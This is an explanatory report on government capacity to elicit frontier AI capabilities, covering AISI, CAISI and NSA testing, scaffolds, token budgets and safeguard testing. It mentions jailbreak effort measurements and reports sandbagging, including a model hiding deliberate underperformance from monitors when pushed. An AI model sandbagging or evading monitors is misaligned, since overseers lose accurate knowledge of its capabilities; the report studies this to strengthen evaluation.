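# Building state capacity for frontier-level capability elicitation of AI models

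## What capability elicitation is and which governments do it

Capability elicitation means finding out the most an AI model can do when a skilled, well-equipped person tests it. Governments do it mainly to learn whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. The answer depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails at a task when given a plain request may succeed when the tester adds software tools, better instructions and more time. A government that tries only the plain request will therefore underestimate the model.

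Test findings can reach the top of government. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The institute had written that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

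The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as a set of experiments, run after training, that unlock or strengthen a model's latent abilities. Elicitation effort means the skill, computing power ("compute"), time and model access that testers use in those experiments. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a more determined user could get from the same model.

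### The techniques

Capture-the-flag tasks are a common way to show what each technique adds. Testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a practice computer system, and the model has to find it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says AISI uses these tasks extensively, partly because they can be scored automatically by whether the model finds the flag.

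Prompting, the technique that requires the fewest resources, means wording the request carefully. A prompt can be a short request such as "Find the flag" or a page of instructions to list the programs running on the target machine, rank their likely weaknesses and try them in order. Testers also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is.

Tools change the task more. With a command line, a model can run the commands it would otherwise only write out, then read the error messages and correct itself. Testers may also give the model internet access or a Python interpreter for running its own programs.

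Another technique is to generate several answers and keep the best. If a model captures the flag on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 10% and ten attempts, the chance is about 65%. Real attempts are rarely independent (a model tends to repeat its mistakes), so the true figure is usually lower. The attacker also has to recognise the good answer, which is easy when the answer is a working break-in and hard when it is a laboratory procedure. The effect of repeated attempts also matters when reading published scores. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives average success rates, generally over ten repeats of each task, so a model that succeeds once in ten attempts scores 0.1, even though an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

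A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for working through many steps. In the flag exercise, it might keep a file of the passwords that failed, return the output of each command to the model, and prompt it to try another route when it stalls. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. AISI measured the effect of scaffolds on SWE-bench, a public set of real software problems, by comparing the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffolds that outsiders had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who tested each new model with only a basic scaffold would therefore have reported less ability than outsiders were already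 getting from an older one. By late 2025 the gap had begun to narrow, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference.

Testers can also run several instances of a model together. For example, one instance proposes a plan for breaking into the target system, a second looks for mistakes in the plan, and a third carries out the corrected version. AISI's list of techniques includes having instances criticise or debate one another.

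All of this uses tokens, the units of text (short words or pieces of longer ones) that a model reads and writes. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens. The token budget is the limit they set for one attempt. Suppose a model needs to examine forty machines on a practice network and the budget runs out after twelve. The evaluators record a failure, though a larger budget alone might have led to a success.

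Fine-tuning, unlike the other techniques, changes the model itself by training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. A tester could fine-tune a model on several hundred solved capture-the-flag exercises and then test it on new ones. Fine-tuning requires either the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) or a service from the developer that runs the extra training for the tester.

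The gain from these techniques varies with the model and the task, and AISI calls the field "part science, part craft". It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. At the upper end, a test of a new model with little elicitation might show capabilities closer to its predecessor's.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and the lower bound

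Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block misuse, so government testers have two things to measure. A capability test measures what the model can do without these safeguards, for instance whether it can write a working attack on a given piece of software. A safeguard test measures how much work it takes to get past the refusals and filters, which practitioners call jailbreaking. AISI reported in late 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the effort required varied widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

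Confusing the two measurements gives false reassurance. If a model refuses to attack the practice server, the scoring software records a failure, just as it would if the model had tried and failed. AISI therefore lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. Evaluators can avoid the problem if the developer gives them a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals or misuse filters weakened or switched off.

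Even without refusals, a model's failure to capture the flag is weaker evidence about its capability than a success, because the failure may be due to the team's methods, tools or token budget. The capability that matters for security is the highest value of $s(e)$, the success rate measured with elicitation effort $e$, over all the efforts a realistic attacker might make. A test samples only one or a few values of $e$, so its result is a lower bound on capability, and the true figure may be much higher.

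In its early account of its methods, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before its results would approach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. Its later trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives reasons why its figures may still be too low. AISI often had no access to fine-tuning services, did not push test-time compute to the maximum, and did not always build scaffolds suited to the task. A well-resourced attacker with access to the model could overcome each of these limitations.

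A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when testers instructed them to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

The lower bound holds only if the test is sound. If testers refine their prompts and scaffolds on the same tasks they use for scoring, the method can end up fitting little besides those tasks, which makes the score too high. AISI therefore uses separate sets of tasks for developing its methods and for the final measurement. A high score is also weaker evidence of the damage a model could do in the real world than of its ability to do the task, because practice systems leave out obstacles such as cost and delay. Even with these caveats, a negative result from a weak test doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

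### The government testers

AI companies test their own models, and so do independent groups. AISI argues that governments should test them too, partly because a state body is independent and has no product to sell. Its other reason is that judging whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker can require sensitive information about weapons and attackers, and governments hold much of it.

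The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, and its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In its first two years it studied more than 30 leading systems. It tests models for cyberattack skills, for knowledge of chemistry and biology and the ability to help with laboratory work in those fields, and for abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers. It also tests safeguards and studies AI's effects on society, including persuasion. Its methods include automatically graded questions, cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for testing attack skills), and trials that compare people who have AI help with people who have only the internet.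 AISI does not certify any model as safe, and in its early account it judged the science too young for that.

The closest American body to it is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the centre took its current name (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing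 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and has examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose parameters anyone can download.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Without published research, outsiders can no longer easily judge how thorough the evaluations are. The centre has, however,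 drafted guidance for evaluating uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people could do without it, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US signals-intelligence agency, gathering intelligence from intercepted communications and computer systems. It also helps defend sensitive government networks. Its formal role in testing models is recent and covers only their cyber capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409, June 2026) gives the NSA's director the job of deciding which models pass a classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The agency already had hands-on experience by then. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 it was one of a handful of federal bodies, including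 CAISSI, with access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the same model through AISI.

It is hard to establish how much elicitation the NSA does. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" might mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. It added that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that companies had begun supplying unreleased models under the new order. The White House had finished the accompanying framework for cyber tests by early August (Stanciuc, 2026,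 *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the government had still not published it in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar testing bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and notes that several use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but using it is weak evidence of elicitation capacity because Inspect can run hasty tests as well as thorough ones.

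In both the UK and the US, government access to closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, rests on voluntary agreements. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The June order leaves this arrangement in place and authorises no mandatory licensing. However, a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of whether a model is dangerous enough to count as covered, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

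AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access can be interrupted, as it was in the autumn of 2026. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models. The White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. AISI doesn't need a company's permission to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though the White House has left them out of the US programme.

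## What it means to match an attacker's effort

An evaluator matches an attacker when the test elicits at least as much capability from the model as the attacker could. A single total, such as money spent, is a poor measure of effort because an evaluator can be ahead of an attacker in one respect and behind in another. Evaluators therefore have to compare skill, compute, time and access separately.

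Skill means being good at working with models (writing prompts, building scaffolds) and knowing the subject, such as network intrusion, well enough to notice a wrong answer. Compute is the processing used to run the model and, where it happens, to fine-tune it. Time is how long people can keep working on one model. Access is what they can do with the model, from sending messages through a public service to changing its parameters.

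The date matters too, because people go on finding better methods after a model's release. Let $C(e,d)$ be the success rate that effort $e$ gets from a model on some dangerous task, using the methods available at date $d$. The elicitation gap is then

$$G = C(e_{\text{attacker}}, d_{\text{later}}) - C(e_{\text{evaluator}}, d_{\text{test}}).$$

Adding and subtracting the attacker's result on the test date splits the gap in two:

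$$G = \underbrace{C(e_{\text{attacker}}, d_{\text{later}}) - C(e_{\text{attacker}}, d_{\text{test}})}_{\text{later methods}} + \underbrace{C(e_{\text{attacker}}, d_{\text{test}}) - C(e_{\text{evaluator}}, d_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in effort}}$$

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator measures a score of 20%, while an attacker's effort would have produced 35% on the same day and produces 50% a year later. With more resources, the evaluator could have closed only half of that 30-point gap on the day of the test, and would need to retest later to capture the other half. AISI's reasons for retesting a model after release include new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods. The gap can also be negative if the evaluator has a reduced-safeguard model and the attacker doesn't.

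Evaluators were already using the term "elicitation gap" in March 2024, when METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, included guidance on these gaps in its testing protocol.

On this definition, an evaluator can be sure of having matched an attacker if it has at least as much of all four quantities, or if it has shown that more of whatever it lacks would no longer raise the score. A single pass rate can't show the latter. The AISI post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't measure how much each further unit of engineering effort would add.

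Falling short on skill alone can matter a great deal. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes results from AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolds. With the model held fixed, publicly ranked scaffolds passed between 20% and 80% of an 89-task benchmark, so an evaluator with the right model and plenty of compute could land anywhere in that range. Compute can make up for some of the missing skill. AgentFlow's search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days and, with an open-weight model, found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. But more compute is not guaranteed to help enough. If a task needs fine-tuning, a larger token budget may not make up for the lack of it.

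### Three attackers

The definition gives different answers for different attackers. The three in this table are illustrations.

| | Criminal group using a closed model | Group fine-tuning an open-weight model six months after release | Foreign state with stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Good at intrusion, uneven with AI | Some machine-learning skill | Specialists in both |
| Compute | Whatever its accounts allow | Rented processors | Large data centres |
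| Time | Until the developer closes the accounts | No outside limit | Possibly years |
| Access | Public service with safeguards and monitoring | Full parameters, no monitoring | Full parameters, no monitoring |
| Hardest part to match | Getting past the safeguards | Six months of new methods | Access, time and compute |

The criminal group has the weakest access, and developers can restrict it further. Before releasing its Astra model, for example, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). A government evaluator working with safeguards off may well get more from such a model than the criminal group ever will. That result shows what the criminals could do if they got past the safeguards, so the evaluator also needs to test the safeguards to find out how likely that is.

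Safeguard tests can mislead when an automated grader miscounts successful attacks. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated jailbreak attempts against each of two older models. An AI judge scored 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a person who read those responses found usable harmful content in none of them. For GPT-4o, the figure after human reading was 45.8%. Only one person did the reading, and automated graders using a published rubric put Claude Sonnet 4 at between 2% and 12%, so its true rate may not be zero. Every other grading method still found a large difference between the models, most of which the AI judge's raw scores had hidden.

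With the open-weight model, access stops being the problem. The evaluator can download the same file as the attacker, strip out the refusals and fine-tune it. What the evaluator can't do on release day is use methods that nobody has invented yet. A test can match the group on all four quantities in January and still understate what the group gets in July. The evaluator could repeat the test in July, but by then nobody can recall the weights. (The model may also start out behind the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute put that lag at four to eight months in its 2025 trends report.)

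The foreign state is the hardest attacker to match because it can change the model's parameters and keep working long after a pre-release test has ended. An evaluator who uses the developer's public service may have equal skill and a generous token budget but still cannot change the parameters. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including Britain and the United States, warns that organisations hosting a model themselves risk running a version degraded by software bugs or heavy compression. It suggests checking for this by comparing results with the developer's published scores. A state that stole the model would face the same problem without the developer's help, though a patient one could probably solve it.

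### How AISI sets the level of effort

Since attackers differ this much, an evaluator has to choose whose effort to imitate. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly for this purpose. It distinguishes attackers by their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the field they want to misuse, and their computing resources for compute-intensive methods such as running several models together. These criteria cover skill and compute, but the evaluator also has to specify the other two quantities, time and access. Otherwise, a result for "a skilled attacker" could refer either to someone with a public account or to someone who holds the weights.

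The experiments follow a checklist that AISI's Science of Evaluations team drew up over two months to make results comparable across the institute's teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as norms that are still changing.

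The international network's guide gives numbers for AISI's practice of keeping tuning tasks separate from scoring tasks. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks. As a rule of thumb, they then tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the set and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. With 100 capture-the-flag exercises, that could mean 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the score. The network calls tuning and scoring on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The risk grows with effort, because more tuning gives more chances to fit the test.

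In its guide, the network defines elicitation as reaching the level relevant to what the evaluator is measuring, which may be below the maximum. It also asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off.

### The argument for state capacity

The argument that governments should build this capacity themselves rests on four premises: the risk from a model depends on what capable attackers can extract from it, measured capability rises with the effort put into elicitation, some attackers will outspend a weak evaluator or use later tools, and developers cannot be the only check on their own models. If all four hold, a government that relies on weak tests will sometimes treat a dangerous model as safe.

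Riegler and colleagues accept that the need for expertise holds back the typical attacker, but argue that it does not hold back the state-aligned groups and organised criminals at whom policy is aimed. They also say that scaffolds become widely available once someone publishes them. They offer no data on what criminal groups can build. Their point about publication is stronger, since anyone can already use the publicly ranked scaffolds.

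The objection is stronger in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk in terms of help for "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An expert evaluator who spots the model's mistakes and corrects them would overstate what a novice could get from it. Matching a novice means limiting the evaluator to a novice's subject knowledge while still allowing good tools, because a novice can download those. The premise therefore needs narrowing. Evaluators should match the attacker who could cause the harm in question, and for some harms that person is not an expert.

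### How much effort adds

The five- to twentyfold figure that AISI cites for the gains from elicitation comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted published results for a range of techniques into "compute-equivalent gains" and ran no experiments themselves. If a model trained with compute $C$ and given the technique performs as well as an unaided model trained with compute $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$ (here $C$ is training compute, not a success rate).

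In one of their examples, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. In another example, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a set of programming problems. The gain was more than 10, but the scaffold used roughly 80 times as much computation per problem.

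Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had estimated gains above 5x, and some were above 20x. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and the estimates were often lower bounds. The "5 to 20x" range comes from Epoch AI's summary of the same title. Gains also varied enormously by task. The method that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions had an estimated gain above 3,900x on instruction-following but none on many other language benchmarks. Every model in the survey is now several generations old, so nobody should use the range to correct a test score in 2026.

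Later measurements are more direct but, even taken together, don't replace the earlier evidence. The gain in AISI's scaffold comparison had begun to narrow by late 2025. AgentFlow's fourfold spread in 2026 is weak evidence against any narrowing, because it compares the best public scaffold with the worst, which a competent evaluator wouldn't choose. AISI has also found that larger token budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks.

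*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) tries to add up the losses from every kind of weak elicitation on one software benchmark. It presents, as an illustration, a nine-step drop from a published score of 80.8% to a hypothetical 9.9%. Only three of the steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the total drop does not measure the effect of effort.

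There is good evidence that more elicitation effort raises measured capability, but no reliable general figure for how much. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gain for each model and task.

### Evaluators' advantages and safety margins

Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. They may get help from the model's developer and access to a version without safeguards, and they can adjust scores in ways that have no equivalent for an attacker. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI says it counted some refusals as successes to get what it called a conservative upper bound. This adjustment corrects only for refusals, so the score is still too low if the model failed because of a poor scaffold. The commentary also suggests that a few large jumps in the scores were artefacts of the adjustment.

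Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in evaluations, is a particular disadvantage for evaluators. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it when testers pushed it to do so (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). This makes a low score a little harder to trust, although it is not evidence that the model lowered its scores in ordinary tests.

A different objection is that matching attackers is unnecessary if there is enough room for error. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. OpenAI similarly applies safety margins under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It used the same reasoning for cyberattacks before Astra's release, when preliminary test results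 were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the highest level in its framework.

Adding a margin is a sensible response to a lower bound, and it costs less than an exhaustive test. The right width depends on the elicitation gap, which high-effort testing measures. If evaluators measure 20%, a ten-point margin is enough when the true figure for a strong attacker is 25%, but not when it is 50%. A very wide margin avoids the need to measure the gap, but it restricts models that are safe, including for people who would use them to defend networks.

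Forecasting could in principle show how wide the margin should be. The post *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* makes such estimates for the techniques that Davidson and colleagues had surveyed, but includes a warning that they involve a lot of guesswork. AISI also sees promise in using elicitation for forecasting, reasoning that the capabilities elicited from today's models with great effort hint at what later models will do. Both approaches need results from high-effort elicitation, so margins and forecasts can reduce the number of full-effort tests a government has to run, but someone still has to run some.

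### Whether developers can be the check

Developers have the best access to their own models, and at least one already promises most of what matching requires. OpenAI's framework says its evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract. It calls for the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, with fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. This written standard is close to the definition above, but its only example of when to fine-tune is a planned release, so it does not settle how evaluations should account for a state that steals the weights.

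The same document describes any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and OpenAI repeats the point in its governance framework. The company accepts that others may get more from its models than it did. Its commitment to outside testing of capabilities is weaker, because it says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing.

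*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Low scores are unsurprising when a young field is judged by the standards of established industries, and a company may do more than it writes down. Still, with scores this low, an outsider cannot infer from the policies alone that a test was thorough.

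Riegler and colleagues add a reason for independent testing that would hold even if the developer were perfectly conscientious. A developer's test shows only what its own prompts, scaffolds and budget brought out, and a team with different ideas might bring out more. They conclude that independent parties need the resources to run the elicitation that the developer cannot. They also concede that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access to a model, because restriction is a reasonable precaution when nobody can say what others will extract from it.

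The US government had to act on such uncertainty in June 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. As Riegler and colleagues point out, there was no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak had added. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after researchers at CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, had tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. Because these were safeguard tests, the case offers little evidence about high-effort capability testing, but it does show a government relying on its own testers to resolve a dispute in which the developer had a stake.

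A private laboratory with enough money and access would also be a check on developers, so the need for an independent tester doesn't by itself show that the tester must be a state body. One reason to use a state body is that, as AISI argues, governments hold sensitive information about weapons and attackers. A government also has to judge the results it receives, and it would struggle to do so without people who know how to produce them.

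### What academic tests measure

University research is the other obvious source of independent evidence, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked how well it keeps up with new models. They searched a large index of scholarly work for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model screened these and kept 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

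Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The shortfall grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the academic lag depends heavily on a guess about dates. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Other assumptions moved the median to between 3.83 and 14.84. Among the 746 scorable papers that did give a usable date, the median was 3.52. The lag appears in every version of the calculation, but only the 3.52 figure doesn't depend on guessed dates.

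This "publication elicitation gap" differs from $G$. It mostly reflects researchers testing an older or cheaper model, whereas $G$ compares two levels of effort on the same model. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it cannot show that a newer model would have changed a paper's conclusion. Papers that reached negative conclusions about AI were no further behind than those that reached positive ones.

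For a government that wants to know what an attacker could extract, the more serious problem is that the papers disclose little about effort. Only 21.2% of full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Of 3,052 full texts that could be checked for every relevant setting, including tools, scaffolds and prompts, 36 reported them all. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. An official who reads that AI fails at some task therefore usually cannot tell how hard the researchers tried to make it succeed.

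## How much compute a realistic test needs

Published tests often leave out the token budget as well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 sources that report results on well-known benchmarks and finds that 42 gave no token limit. Without knowing the limit, readers can't tell whether a model scored low only because it ran out of tokens.

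### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use test-time compute serially, on one long attempt in which the model reads its own results and adjusts its approach, or in parallel, on separate attempts that each start from scratch. With 50 million tokens, that could mean one attempt of 50 million or ten of 5 million. Separate attempts help when a model tends to commit early to a bad idea. But if the task takes 8 million tokens, all ten attempts will run out of tokens before finishing.

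McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared spending a token budget on one attempt with splitting it across ten, averaging the results over six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where the model works through a command line, the share rose from 66% to 72%, and splitting helped only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less, and three of them did worse on a maths benchmark when the budget was split. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but breaking into a network is more like TerminalBench than an exam, so an evaluator with a limited token budget would probably do better with a few long attempts than many short ones.

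A cap on the length of each attempt cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from mid-2026, compares how long tasks take a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. It covers 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. AISI fitted a power law: if a task takes a person time $h$, the tokens $T$ that an agent needs grow roughly as

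$$T \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the exponent allows (an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task). Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. But longer tasks clearly need more tokens, so a token cap limits the length of task a model can complete. With 2.5 million tokens, a model can finish most ten-minute tasks that it is able to do, but it cannot finish a twenty-hour task, however good it is.

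### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to use small budgets. Older models lost track of what they had done and got stuck after a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results suggesting that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model acts and reads the result. To sustain such long attempts, AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier record so that the model can continue when the full text exceeds what it can read at once. Irregular did something similar.

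Success rates kept rising with the token budget, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve them. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field.

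The runs were cheap. AISI's cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but comparing older and newer models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters.

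### Capability curves

If success depends on the budget, a single score describes one point on a capability curve, which plots success against the compute allowed. McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from long attempts. For each of $N$ attempts they note $\kappa_i$, the number of tokens used when the attempt first succeeded. On a pass-or-fail task the curve is then

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of attempts with } \kappa_i \le t}{N}.$$

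One set of runs at the largest budget therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to pay for separate tests.

AISI used such data to re-estimate time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

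A larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. A trend fitted to one year of frontier models is a weak basis for a forecast, and the 14-hour figure presumably depends on a small number of very long tasks. The sevenfold difference between budgets is harder to dismiss because it comes from the same suite of tasks.

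The gains vary a lot outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models improved when the budget exceeded what published tests typically allow. Where typical budgets span a range, this table uses the top of the range as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
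| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The software gains are smaller than the improvement of about 25% that AISI reported on the same two software benchmarks in its mid-2026 post, because AISI measured from 1 million tokens and these gains were measured from the most generous published budgets, which were already well past that.

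Scores plateau most clearly on HealthBench, where every model levels off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds, and a model can't check a medical answer this way. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the automated grader or the scaffold may be responsible. Models still scored much higher on HealthBench when they made ten separate attempts and only the best counted, so the plateau applies only to lengthening an attempt. It would be risky to assume that scores on biology tests level off at the same point.

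### Extrapolating from a cheaper test

AISI gives an illustration of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. Its cyber results rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, meaning that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 to 50 million takes $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ doublings, so the illustration implies

$$\frac{30 - 5}{4.64} \approx 5.4 \text{ points per doubling.}$$

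To reach 50%, the model would need another 20 points, or about 3.7 doublings:

$$50 \text{ million} \times 2^{3.7} \approx 650 \text{ million tokens.}$$

One such attempt would cost just under $800 at the price of AISI's most expensive run. Evaluators would save a lot if they could rely on this kind of calculation, and AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheap runs.

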